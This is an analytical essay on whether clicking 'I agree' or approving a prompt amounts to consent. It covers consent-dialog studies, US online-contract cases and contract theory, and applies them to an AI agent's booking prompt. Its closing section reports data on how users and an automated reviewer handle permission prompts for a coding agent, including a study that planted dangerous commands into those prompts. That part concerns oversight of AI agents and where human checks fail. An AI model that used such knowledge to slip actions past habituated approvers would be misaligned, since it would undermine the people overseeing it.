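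People may have picked up the habit from licence agreements, which they learned to accept unread. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although psychologists had generally found that politeness makes people more willing to agree. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that users had become accustomed to dialogs that they had to accept in order to continue. The voluntary wording may also simply have reminded people that they could refuse. Although these users had chosen to install a privacy tool, many still seem to have responded to how the dialog looked.

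This makes needless prompts more harmful than they appear. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* treats each prompt as taking attention away from every other message that needs it, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. A company that adds a prompt may gain some legal protection or a record of consent, while the lost attention mostly hurts users and the makers of other software. Each company therefore has reason to show more prompts than would be best for everyone.

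Approval prompts for AI agents have the same problems, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) argue in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In the travel case, most of the 40 harmless steps before the booking probably weren't worth 15 seconds of attention each. The booking was worth more, at least if it looked likely to contain something unexpected, but the user could only have noticed that by stopping to look.

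## When do courts treat a click as agreement?

American courts usually hold people to contracts they didn't read, because assent depends on outward conduct, a principle lawyers call the objective theory of assent. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, people show agreement if they have reason to believe that the other side will infer it from what they do.

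In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the example of a customer at a car dealership who signs a document headed "contract" without reading it. A court would probably enforce the terms, because a reasonable dealer would take the signature as acceptance. Lawyers often speak of a "duty to read". Nobody is punished for not reading a contract, but the customer can't use that as a reason to escape it later, because otherwise no seller could rely on a signature.

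The same theory protects people from terms they had no reason to look for. If a company puts its terms in something that doesn't look like a contract, a reasonable person wouldn't realize there was an offer to accept, so nothing they do can count as accepting it. Most disputes over online terms are therefore about whether the screen made it clear enough that there were terms to read.

### The test for online terms

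Nearly all the recent cases involve arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often rule out class actions. A customer sues, the company asks the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, and the judge must decide whether the customer agreed to the terms. The company has the burden of proof. Federal courts apply state contract law to this question and have generally treated the states' rules as much the same.

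A company can win by showing actual notice, meaning that the customer knew about the terms and went ahead anyway. Companies can seldom prove that, so they usually argue inquiry notice, meaning that a reasonable person would have known that terms applied, even without reading them. The company must show that the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the customer then did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

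Judges decide whether a notice was conspicuous by looking at how cluttered the page was, how close the notice was to the button, and whether its size and colour made it stand out. They also consider the kind of transaction. The Sixth Circuit explains that people who open an account expect terms to govern the relationship, but people buying a pair of socks may not.

Whether an act unambiguously showed agreement depends mostly on wording. A click on "Continue" doesn't by itself show agreement. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the notice must explain that the click will count as agreement. "By clicking Continue, you agree to the Terms" is enough, while "I agree to the Terms" above a "Continue" button is not.

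Lawyers sort online agreements into four rough types.

| Type | How the user supposedly agrees | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | By using a site that has a link to its terms somewhere | Courts usually refuse to enforce it, because users may not know that the terms exist |
| Sign-in wrap | By signing up, buying or continuing, near a notice that this accepts linked terms | It depends on the screen |
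| Clickwrap | By ticking a box or pressing a button that says "I agree" | Courts usually enforce it |
| Scrollwrap | By pressing "I agree" after scrolling through all the terms | Courts usually enforce it, and it gives the strongest notice |

These labels don't settle much about whether a user agreed. Florida's courts recognize only browsewrap and clickwrap, so they may call a page browsewrap when a California court would call it a sign-in wrap. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed these cases for many years, argues in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* for abandoning the labels, because judges apply the same two requirements anyway.

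Clicking a button that says "I agree" may not be enough to bind a user to the terms. In *Seneca v. Homeaglow*, customers of a cleaning service had clicked "I Agree, Get Clean!" In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that they had not accepted the disputed terms because the notice of them was too hard to see.

### How the test developed

In an early case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and resold the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. He couldn't have read the licence before paying, because it was inside the box. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, still enforced the licence because the box mentioned it, the program displayed it and wouldn't let him proceed until he accepted, and he could have returned the software.

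In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), Netscape offered free software with a "Download" button but mentioned the licence only further down the page, where people had to scroll to see it. The Second Circuit held that people who pressed the button had not agreed to the licence. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller linked to its terms on every page, sometimes right beside the checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't enough, because nothing told shoppers that buying meant accepting the terms.

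In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), by contrast, the Second Circuit enforced Uber's terms. The payment screen had a few fields for card details and a large "Register" button, with small print lower down stating that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. The court enforced them because the screen was uncluttered, the link to the terms stood out, and people opening an account with Uber would expect to deal with it again.

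The Sixth Circuit contrasts that screen with the one in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), where a marketing company offered gift cards and free samples. Its page had a large button reading "This is correct, Continue!" The words "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" appeared above the button in tiny gray type. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the rest of the page drew attention away from the notice, and that the notice never explained that pressing the button counted as agreeing. As a simple fix, it suggested beginning the notice with "By clicking the Continue button".

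### Three screens at ClassPass

In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a trial of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. The first month cost $39, and each month after that cost $79. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms, and she sued after it resumed the charges about a year later. She had clicked through three screens that mentioned the terms, but two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025) that she had never agreed to them.

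One screen had a field for her email address, followed by a "Continue" button, a "Sign up with Facebook" button, and a gray notice, in the smallest type on the page, that clicking either button meant agreeing to the terms. The wording was good, but the majority thought that someone using email would have no reason to read past the Facebook button. The next screen had a field for her name and the notice right above the button. The notice there began "By signing up", but the button was labeled "Continue".

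The last screen took her card details. The words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a "Redeem now" button, with no explanation that pressing the button meant agreeing. A nearby question about gift cards might have led a user to think that "Redeem" referred to a gift card. ClassPass asked the judges to consider the whole sequence of screens, but the majority answered that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". It described a user who pressed "Continue" three times and then "Redeem now", with only a vague idea of what she had joined.

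Judge Jay Bybee dissented. Chabolla had seen three notices, each just above or below a button, and had clicked each time. By the last screen she had entered her name, email address and card number, so in his view any reasonable person would know that pressing the button meant agreeing to the terms.

The Ninth Circuit went further seven weeks later in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). JustAnswer connects people with experts. Its customers paid $1 to $5 for an answer, and under the terms this enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The site had changed over time, so customers had seen different payment pages. One page had gray text on a gray background, some distance from the button. A later page had more legible text, but it was still small and not next to the button.

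Three customers saw a page with a "Connect now" button and a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, beside a statement beginning "I agree". The statement never explained that pressing "Connect now" meant agreeing, so the court didn't need to decide whether the customers would have noticed it. The result might have been different if they had ticked the box themselves.

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one arguing that the precedent he had just applied was wrong. He pointed out that under the objective theory, the other side only has to be able to reasonably infer agreement, and that nobody has to spell out what a signature means on paper. Even under California law, he preferred the approach of the Second Circuit, which in 2023 had enforced terms after a notice that began "I agree" and had no "By clicking" clause. The two courts therefore disagree about the rule itself,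 as well as about particular screens.

Nelson is probably right about traditional contract law. But it makes some sense to require an explanation, because people press "Continue" many times a day for reasons that have nothing to do with contracts, whereas a signature line on paper has a familiar meaning.

### Opposite results in 2026

Michael Dahdah visited the website LowerMyBills three times to find out what he could save by refinancing his mortgage. He entered his details and pressed a large green button labelled "Calculate". Much smaller text underneath stated that clicking the button meant consenting to the terms. The next page had a "Calculate your FREE results" button and a similar notice. Dahdah later sued Rocket Mortgage, an affiliated lender, alleging that it had called him at least eight times in four days although he was on a do-not-call list.

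The Sixth Circuit held that he had agreed to arbitrate. It called the question close and accepted that the type was very small. But the main page was uncluttered, the link was bright blue, and the notice was directly below the only button, where automatic scrolling kept it in view. The judges also thought that someone using a lender-referral service would expect to hear from lenders.

Roger Tejon subscribed to Zeus, a video service, on a page titled "Choose your plan". The page had two large red buttons above small gray text with an underlined link to the terms. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit majority held that the buttons and the surrounding text about payment and age limits made the link too easy to miss. It added that Zeus could simply have written on the page that subscribing meant accepting arbitration. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented because she thought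 no reasonably prudent person would have missed a light gray link on a black background, right below the buttons.

The law firm Proskauer considers these two rulings compatible because the screens and the state law differed. They did differ, but Tejon was paying for a subscription that renewed automatically, so he had more reason to expect terms than Dahdah, who paid nothing and wanted a calculation. In *The Sixth Circuit Wades Into Online TOS Formation*, Goldman doubts that a California court would have ruled as the Sixth Circuit did, because the Sixth Circuit applied California law without mentioning *Godun*.

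*Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc.* (2026) produced both results in one lawsuit. Three customers sued Cleo, which runs a personal finance app. All three had joined through a 2019 screen that linked to the terms but didn't explain what would count as accepting them, and a federal judge in the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that pressing "Continue" there had not bound them. In 2025, during the lawsuit, the app showed new terms to everyone who wanted to keep using it. According to the court, Cleo's records show that two of the three customers clicked "I agree".

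The judge paused those two customers' claims so they could go to arbitration, even though the dispute began before the customers clicked. The third customer, Mark Cave, had used only the earlier screen and could stay in court. Cleo AI's *Notice of Appeal* (2026) challenges the ruling on Cave.

### Are the rulings predictable?

In his ClassPass dissent, Bybee warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". He seemed to be proved right in *Blackburn v. ClassPass* (2026), where a federal judge in California enforced the company's terms against a customer who had joined in 2019, only months before Chabolla did. Goldman, in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*, compares this area of law to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along.

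The two ClassPass cases are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Blackburn signed up through Facebook, and the notice was just below the button she pressed, whereas Chabolla used email and had no reason to look there. Blackburn's checkout notice also began "By clicking the Redeem now button", an explanation that Chabolla's lacked. Other parts of the ruling are harder to defend. One notice in Blackburn's case referred to "sign up with Facebook" although the button read "Continue with Facebook", and a similar mismatch had helped Chabolla win. The judge pointed to a large "Sign up" heading at the top of the page.

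Rulings since then have also depended on layout. In July 2026 a California appeals court enforced the terms of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, in *Wilkins v. Cruise*. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) describes an uncluttered screen with two sentences, one in bold beginning "By continuing, you agree". In August a federal judge rejected the terms of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* recounts that the notice of the terms came after four sign-up buttons and then the words "Already have an account? Sign in". The judge reasoned that new users would stop reading at a line that didn't apply to them.

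Bybee's prediction was therefore largely correct, but companies can avoid most of the uncertainty. Goldman advises them to require two clicks, one to tick a box accepting the terms and another to complete the transaction. He thought ClassPass's screens should have passed under the earlier cases, but he had little sympathy for the company because it could have added a click at checkout with minimal effect on sales. Two clicks do seem to help. In *Massel v. SuccessfulMatch* (2025), covered in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2025), the court enforced a dating site's terms because the customer had to tick an "Agree" box, even though the links weren't in a contrasting colour.

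In Pennsylvania's state courts, even a clear "I agree" may not bind a user to an arbitration clause. Montgomery McCracken's *The Chilutti Test Returns* describes a May 2026 case about Empower, a consumer finance app. Its registration screen told users they were agreeing to its terms, and the first page of those terms announced the arbitration agreement in bold type. The court refused to enforce the arbitration agreement because the registration screen didn't tell the customer she was giving up a jury trial. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pennsylvania Courts Raise the Bar for Clickwrap Arbitration Clauses* (2026) advises companies to put that warning on the screen before the customer clicks "I agree", and to use the word "waive". Unlike the Ninth Circuit's test, this rule requires companies to show an important term even to people who never open the link.

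Goldman's other complaint is that judges decide what a reasonable user would notice without any evidence about users. Goldman observes in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation* that neither the majority nor the dissent in the Tejon ruling cited any research. This seems the stronger objection. Companies could test whether people who used a screen knew afterwards that they had accepted terms, and judges could ask for the results.

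Such tests would probably not show that clearer notices make people read the terms, since software buyers hardly ever opened the licence even when they had to click "I agree" beside a link to it. But a better screen might let people know that they are making a contract, even if they ignore its terms.

### Whether the customer read the terms

None of these rulings depended on whether the customer had read anything. In Chabolla's case, the judges relied on sample screenshots from ClassPass, and both sides accepted that she had seen something similar. If the parties agree on what the screen looked like, judges usually decide without a jury whether the customer agreed to the terms.

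A particular customer's knowledge can matter little, as the District of Delaware's *Maggi v. International Travel Network, LLC* (2026) shows. Sandra Maggi wanted to visit her son in Italy but had never bought a plane ticket. A friend booked for her while a travel agent guided the friend through the website by phone. The friend added a service that helped customers get refunds, and clicked to confirm having read and accepted the terms. Maggi's husband then needed heart surgery, so neither of them travelled. The company refunded his ticket but not hers.

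Maggi argued that she hadn't read the terms, clicked anything or heard about arbitration. The judge, Stephanos Bibas, sent her case to arbitration anyway. He called it "understandable" to click "I agree" without reading, but held that people who do so are still bound by the terms. Maggi's friend had reason to believe that permission to buy the tickets included permission to accept the seller's terms. Maggi also argued that the travel agent knew she hadn't read the terms and should have warned her about the arbitration clause, but Bibas replied that the law doesn't require such a warning.

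### Limits on what a valid click can impose

A customer who has accepted the terms can still object to their content. American courts refuse to enforce a contract or clause that is unconscionable, which usually requires both an unfair process, such as a lack of meaningful choice, and terms that unreasonably favour the company. California courts use a sliding scale, so a very harsh term needs less evidence of an unfair process.

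Maggi failed on both counts. Not knowing about a clause wasn't enough to make the process unfair, and she could have opted out of arbitration by emailing the company within 30 days. The clause applied to both sides and let customers use a small claims court. The opt-out is weak protection in practice, because someone who doesn't read the terms won't know it exists.

A company can also lose by giving itself too much power to change the terms. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), which Goldman also discusses, tenants had to tick a box accepting the terms before they could pay their rent online. The terms let the company change them at any time without notice, and bound anyone who visited the site after a change. The Fourth Circuit held that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory, because it could escape its obligations whenever it liked.

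Federal law limits these defences. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that California couldn't treat most bans on class actions in consumer arbitration clauses as unconscionable. A customer with a small claim therefore often has more to gain from showing that the screen was defective than that the clause was unfair. This helps explain why so many cases are about fonts and buttons.

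European Union law relies much more on reviewing the terms themselves. Under a 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a term that the parties didn't negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Such a term does not bind the consumer, even if the seller displayed it clearly and the consumer clicked "I agree". The rest of the contract remains binding if it can work without that term. National courts that have the necessary facts must consider whether a term is unfair, even if the consumer doesn't raise the issue.

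An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, including terms that make consumers take disputes only to arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules and terms that consumers had no real chance to see before making the contract. But courts can't use the directive to review the price or the main subject of the contract if the seller stated them in plain language. Treating these differently from other terms fits the evidence on reading fairly well, since people who skip the terms often still know what they are buying and what it costs.

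### The $480 booking on a merchant's own page

Suppose the user in the travel case had booked directly on a merchant's website, on a page that looked just like prompt 41, with the airline, a "Complete booking, $480" button and a link. The click would almost certainly have formed a contract to buy the flight for $480, because the button stated the price and described the purchase.

But nothing on the page indicates that pressing the button accepts the terms behind the link. That was the problem in *Nguyen*, so a court following the Ninth Circuit would probably enforce neither the fare condition nor the membership. The user would save the renewal fees, but being free of the fare condition might not help them much, since American contract law gives buyers no general right to a refund if they change their minds.

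The merchant could improve its position by adding a line directly above the button, with the links in blue: "By clicking Complete booking, you agree to the Fare Rules and Membership Terms." Most courts would probably then enforce the fare rules. Enforcement of the membership terms would be less certain, because someone buying a single flight may not expect a continuing relationship. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) describes a case in which a court refused to enforce terms for this sort of reason, even though the notice was close to a "Place Order" button. In *Godun*, the Ninth Circuit also required companies to make it clear when a customer making a one-time purchase is agreeing to later charges.

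If the merchant made the user tick a box accepting both sets of terms, the user would be in much the same position as Maggi. An American court would probably enforce both unless a term was unconscionable or a special rule on subscriptions required more. A European court could still examine whether the renewal term was fair.

In all three versions, a user who clicked within a second would get the same result as one who looked at the page for ten minutes. On the original page, a user who opened the link could even be worse off, because the merchant could then argue that they had actual notice of the membership and booked anyway.

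## Why should terms nobody read bind anyone?

American courts enforce most of the terms behind an "I agree" button, although judges know that customers hardly ever open them. Contract scholars have argued for more than a century about whether enforcing unread terms is justified. Defenders usually claim that customers consent to these terms in a loose sense that doesn't require knowing what they say. Critics think this sense is so loose that it covers almost anything a company puts in them.

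### Blanket assent

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, proposed a compromise in 1960. He conceded that people who sign a form don't assent to its individual clauses. In his view, they specifically assent to the broad type of transaction and to the "few dickered terms", the ones they haggled over. They also give a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided its terms aren't unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the reasonable meaning of the dickered terms. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, counts this among the main defences of enforcing boilerplate, the standard terms that one side writes and offers without negotiation.

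Suppose someone buys a blue sofa for $900 and signs the shop's form without reading it. On Llewellyn's view, the buyer has probably agreed to a clause that gives customers a week to report damage. A clause that lets the shop deliver a different sofa would not bind the buyer, because it would defeat the deal they thought they were making.

According to McCoy (2025), courts generally infer blanket assent if the company gave proper notice of its terms. They have been less willing to apply the conditions Llewellyn attached to that assent to protect customers. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* contains a similar exception for terms that the company has reason to believe the customer would have refused if they had known about them. But as Wilkinson-Ryan explains, most courts outside insurance law have rejected the related idea that a form should match customers' reasonable expectations. Customers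 therefore rely mainly on unconscionability, which seldom helps against ordinary hidden fees or arbitration clauses.

### Agreeing to be bound

Barnett (2002), in *Consenting to Form Contracts*, traces the hostility towards form contracts to the belief that contracts are made of promises, since it is hard to see how someone can promise to do something they have never heard of. Barnett bases contracts on consent instead, meaning outwardly showing an intention to be legally bound. People can show that intention without knowing all the details. Someone who bids for the contents of a locked storage unit, for example, knowingly takes a chance on what is inside.

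Barnett considers form contracts entirely legitimate on this basis. He defends *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held passengers from Washington State to a clause on their tickets that required them to sue in Florida. But he accepts that judges may scrutinize some form terms more closely than terms in other agreements. Ching (2024) points out in *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* that this raises the question of what limits such consent has. Some scholars think people consent to everything except the radically unexpected, and others think they consent only to what they specifically negotiated. Ching thinks they consent to pay the market price.

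In *Boilerplate* (2012), Margaret Jane Radin rejects the idea that people agree to give up rights just because they know that forms often contain terms waiving them. She is also concerned about the mass use of the same terms. A storage bidder risks only their own money, but a company that puts the same waiver in millions of contracts can largely cancel a right that a legislature gave to everyone.

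Feldman, in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*, objects that Radin is reviving the subjective theory of contract, which makes agreement depend on what people had in mind, whereas courts go by outward conduct. This is a reasonable answer to Radin's argument about consent, but it doesn't address her concern about rights, because the company would still have replaced the legislature's rule with its own even if every customer had read the waiver.

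### Is agreeing in ignorance unusual?

Barnes argues in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, a February 2026 article, that contract law regularly binds people who don't know everything they are agreeing to. Barnes is replying to critics, who often treat unread terms as an exception to how contracts normally work.

One of Barnes's examples is conscious ignorance. A court may undo a contract if both sides were mistaken about an important fact, but usually not if the person who wants out knew they lacked the information and went ahead anyway. If someone sells an odd-looking stone for $5 without having it examined, they can't demand it back when it turns out to be a diamond. Similarly, a customer who clicks "I agree" usually knows there are terms they haven't read.

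One weakness of the comparison is that neither side knew what the stone was, whereas a company knows what is in its own form. The argument also applies only when customers know that they don't know the terms, so it can't cover terms they had no reason to suspect were there.

Barnes also relies on incorporation by reference, which makes a separate document part of a contract if the contract clearly refers to it. The law firm Benesch describes a ruling that applied this rule to regulations behind a link. The references can form a chain, as in a Delaware case covered in Morris James' *Chancery Binds Party to Contract Amendment He Claimed Not to Have Read*. In January 2025, a man named Lafferty signed an agreement about his stake in a company. That agreement incorporated an earlier notice, which was subject to a revised company agreement that required arbitration. The court held him to the revised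 agreement.

Barnes concludes that attacking consent is a mistake and that legislatures should instead regulate particular harmful terms. *Defending Form Contract Consent* adds that a customer who signs without reading still exercises autonomy, because not reading is a reasonable choice in the circumstances.

In *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*, also from February 2026, Boyack disputes that customers have meaningfully chosen the terms. She argues that courts now find agreement in passive and unknowing conduct, then treat text that one company wrote and controls as if both sides had chosen it. When nobody reads the terms, the company can make them harsher without anyone noticing. Barnes could answer that this is why legislatures should act, but under Barnes's approach, a harsh new clause will usually bind customers until legislatures do.

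Barnes argues convincingly that people can make contracts without knowing every term, but it doesn't follow that they should be able to make click-through contracts this way. The familiar doctrines mostly developed for people who had some reason to look into what they were signing, and someone installing a free app has very little reason to do so.

### Does it matter that the form is online?

Nancy Kim, whose book *Wrap Contracts* appeared in 2013, thinks clickwraps and browsewraps have made the problem worse. A company that doubles the length of a paper form pays for more printing, and customers can see that the form is thick. Online, the extra pages are hidden behind the same link. Kim (2015) calls digital contracting "essentially frictionless". A longer document may cost slightly more in legal fees, but in-house lawyers can limit the expense, and some small firms may copy terms from other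 websites. Kim argues that companies have responded with more contracts and more onerous terms.

Hillman and Rachlinski accept that the internet may give companies more opportunity to exploit customers, but they see no need for a new legal framework. They would apply blanket assent to online terms, with unconscionability and reasonable expectations as safeguards. This would answer Kim better if courts applied both safeguards, but most have dropped the second.

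Robin Kar and Radin made a more radical proposal in 2019. They call much online boilerplate "pseudo-contract" because companies create obligations with text that never becomes part of a common understanding. *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy* (Kar and Yu, 2025) explains how judges could distinguish pseudo-contract from contract. A judge would first ask whether the parties made a contract at all, then imagine the transaction as a conversation and ask whether the disputed text could plausibly have been part of it if both people were cooperating to reach an agreement.

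The test draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain norms, such as being clear and saying neither too much nor too little. A shop assistant who recited 2,500 words of legal terms while selling a $30 program would break both norms. Kar and Radin therefore argue that the recital would add nothing to the agreement, and that the same text behind a link adds nothing either.

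One difficulty for Kar and Radin's test is that the assistant could just say, "Our usual terms apply," and the customer could answer, "Fine." That exchange is short, clear and cooperative, but it looks a lot like blanket assent. The test seems better at excluding surprising terms, which an honest assistant would have mentioned, than at excluding boilerplate in general.

Oman (2017) argues that meaningful consent isn't necessary to justify enforcing a contract, because other mechanisms help to prevent bad deals. This argument could justify binding people who never read the terms, but only if those mechanisms work. Competition for informed shoppers looks like a weak safeguard, since so few people open a licence. Customers might instead complain once a clause hurts them, and companies might give way to protect their reputations, but experiments on how people judge non-readers cast doubt on that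 too.

### Blaming the person who didn't read

Wilkinson-Ryan asked 100 people about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and later finds a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some read that the contract was two pages long and others that it was 15. In the first group, 76% thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read the contract, compared with 34% in the second. But almost as many thought he had consented to the fee when the contract was long (82%) as when it was short (86%). Over 80% of each group also wanted such hidden fees banned.

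People seem more willing to say that someone consented to a term after something has gone wrong. In another of Wilkinson-Ryan's experiments, a woman named Jill buys a car with a warranty that excludes vandalism, a term she hasn't read. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that she had consented to the exclusion. The average was 4.66 if the story stopped there and 5.55 if someone then scratched her car. The scratch can't have changed what Jill agreed to when she bought the car. A similar story about home insurance produced a smaller difference that may have been due to chance.

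People may find it easier to blame others for not reading contracts because they overestimate how much they would read themselves. Wilkinson-Ryan's participants estimated that they would read or skim 65% of a three-page credit card contract, but that the average consumer would read or skim only 33%.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, studied cases in which the seller had lied. In one, a car salesman tells William that a payment plan has no fees, but the paperwork William signs unread includes a $2.99 fee on every payment. The researchers compared people recruited online with students and alumni of the Harvard and Yale law schools, with just under 60 people in each group.

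| Share who agreed that | General public | Legally trained |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 32% | 21% |

The two groups differed significantly about the law and about consent, but not about fairness. Most of the general public thought that William was bound by a fee he shouldn't have to pay. *Defending Form Contract Consent* cites research on consumer attitudes as evidence that people accept the legal view of their consent. The answers about William suggest that many people accept that view as a fact about the law but think the result is unfair.

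Such beliefs can stop people from complaining. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked another 100 people what they would do in a similar position. When the fee was in the paperwork, 73% said they would just pay it, and only 10% mentioned legal action. When the salesman told the same lie but the paperwork didn't mention a fee, 15% said they would just pay, and 57% mentioned legal action. People who felt bound were also unlikely to complain to the manager or warn other customers, so the company's reputation would hardly suffer. The clause greatly changed what people thought they could do afterwards, even though it went unread and had no effect on the decision to buy.

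These answers are about imaginary purchases, and someone who has actually lost money might be angrier. People also have some reason to be pessimistic about the courts. In a real mortgage case that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers used for another story, a loan officer had misdescribed a penalty for early repayment, and a federal appeals court still held the borrowers to the written terms. But American law often helps people whom a seller has deceived, regardless of the fine print. Participants became more willing to sue and less sure that William had consented when Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told them that the lie might let him escape the contract. An apparently moral view about consent therefore seems to come partly from a mistake about the law.

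### Is an agent's prompt more like a price or a form?

In the travel case, the user didn't negotiate the price in prompt 41, "Complete booking, $480", but consumers rarely do. A price still resembles Llewellyn's "dickered" (negotiated) terms because people notice it, compare it with other prices and refuse if it is too high. Legal scholars call such terms salient. McCoy describes how drafters set out to organize a new restatement of consumer contract law around salience instead of notice, because they thought notice meant little if nobody read the terms.

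This is a reason to give approval of one named purchase more weight than a click on "I agree", at least for what the prompt shows. The usual excuse for not reading, that it would take too long, doesn't apply to a prompt of two words and a price. Kar and Radin's test gives the same result, because a human travel agent could easily ask on the phone whether to book the flight for $480, and a "yes" would cover the flight and the price.

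Repetition weakens the comparison. A price is salient only if the person is paying attention, and the user may not be after approving 40 harmless steps with the same button. Someone who clicks within a second may have seen "$480" but has hardly had time to consider it. Their click still deserves some weight as agreement to the price, but less than that of a shopper who compared fares before checking out.

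A permission prompt may also not look like a contract. LexisNexis' *Drafting Blunder* quotes a judge who held that a passenger's ticket was so plainly a contract that anyone who didn't read it took the risk. The paper contrasts the ticket with documents that serve several purposes, which people may accept without realizing they contain contract terms. A user could reasonably think that prompt 41 only asks whether their own software may proceed, when the link behind it also leads to a seller's terms.

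The membership is much more like boilerplate, and even blanket assent probably wouldn't cover it, because it would turn a single $480 purchase into a continuing expense and so change the meaning of the deal the user saw. Conscious ignorance doesn't help the seller, because nothing in the prompt indicated that there was a membership. Incorporation by reference requires a clear reference, and a link alone probably isn't one. Barnett's theory may be the most favourable to the seller, but the click would still have to show an intention to be bound by more than a flight booking.

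In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2013) propose that terms worse than consumers expect be presumed unenforceable unless the company discloses them more prominently. They asked Facebook users what they expected the site's unread terms to contain, and found that users were right about many of them but too optimistic about a few. A renewing membership attached to a plane ticket would very likely fall under this rule.

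The two sides would disagree about the non-refundable fare. Llewellyn could include it in the blanket assent, since many cheap tickets have this condition and the user still gets the flight they saw at the price shown. Kar and Radin could reply that a cooperative travel agent would have mentioned it. Adding "non-refundable" to the prompt would take one word, so there is little excuse for leaving it behind a link.

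The user may never raise any of these arguments. When the membership renews, they will see that the charge was in terms they could have opened and that the log records their approval. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also tested stories in which the seller didn't lie and the customer hadn't read about a fee. In each story, about two-thirds of participants said they would just pay.

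## Do people check an AI agent's actions before approving them?

People may not read permission prompts, even though the prompts are usually quick to read. Direct evidence about AI agents is recent and mostly concerns programmers.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests many users click reflexively. The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so the share of prompts users refuse seems to have fallen by more than half.

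But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, 30 of which they should refuse. One reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30. The other reads none and refuses 30 at random, which stops about one bad action on average. Both users approve 97% of the prompts. The rise from 93% is also ambiguous, because newer models may propose fewer bad actions.

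Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is good evidence that people don't accept everything the program shows them. It is weaker evidence of whether they neglect permission prompts, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, while permission prompts can cover steps few people have strong views on, such as how an agent lists the files in a folder.

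### One dangerous command per session

To measure attention, researchers need to know which prompts people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

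Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the AI model that checks actions in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of this table follows from how often the two disagreed, which the company also reports.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

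The testers would have added little as a second check after the automated reviewer. They caught six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others. For example, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hurrying from the start.

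A bigger weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing real at stake. Some may have clicked through because they felt safe, as in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, though knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. On balance, programmers probably refuse dangerous commands more often on their own computers than the testers did, but they would have to refuse more than six times as many to match the automated reviewer.

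Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the automated reviewer blocked them in this experiment. These false alarms matter because a tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command but been useless as a reviewer. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that a previous version of the automated reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work.

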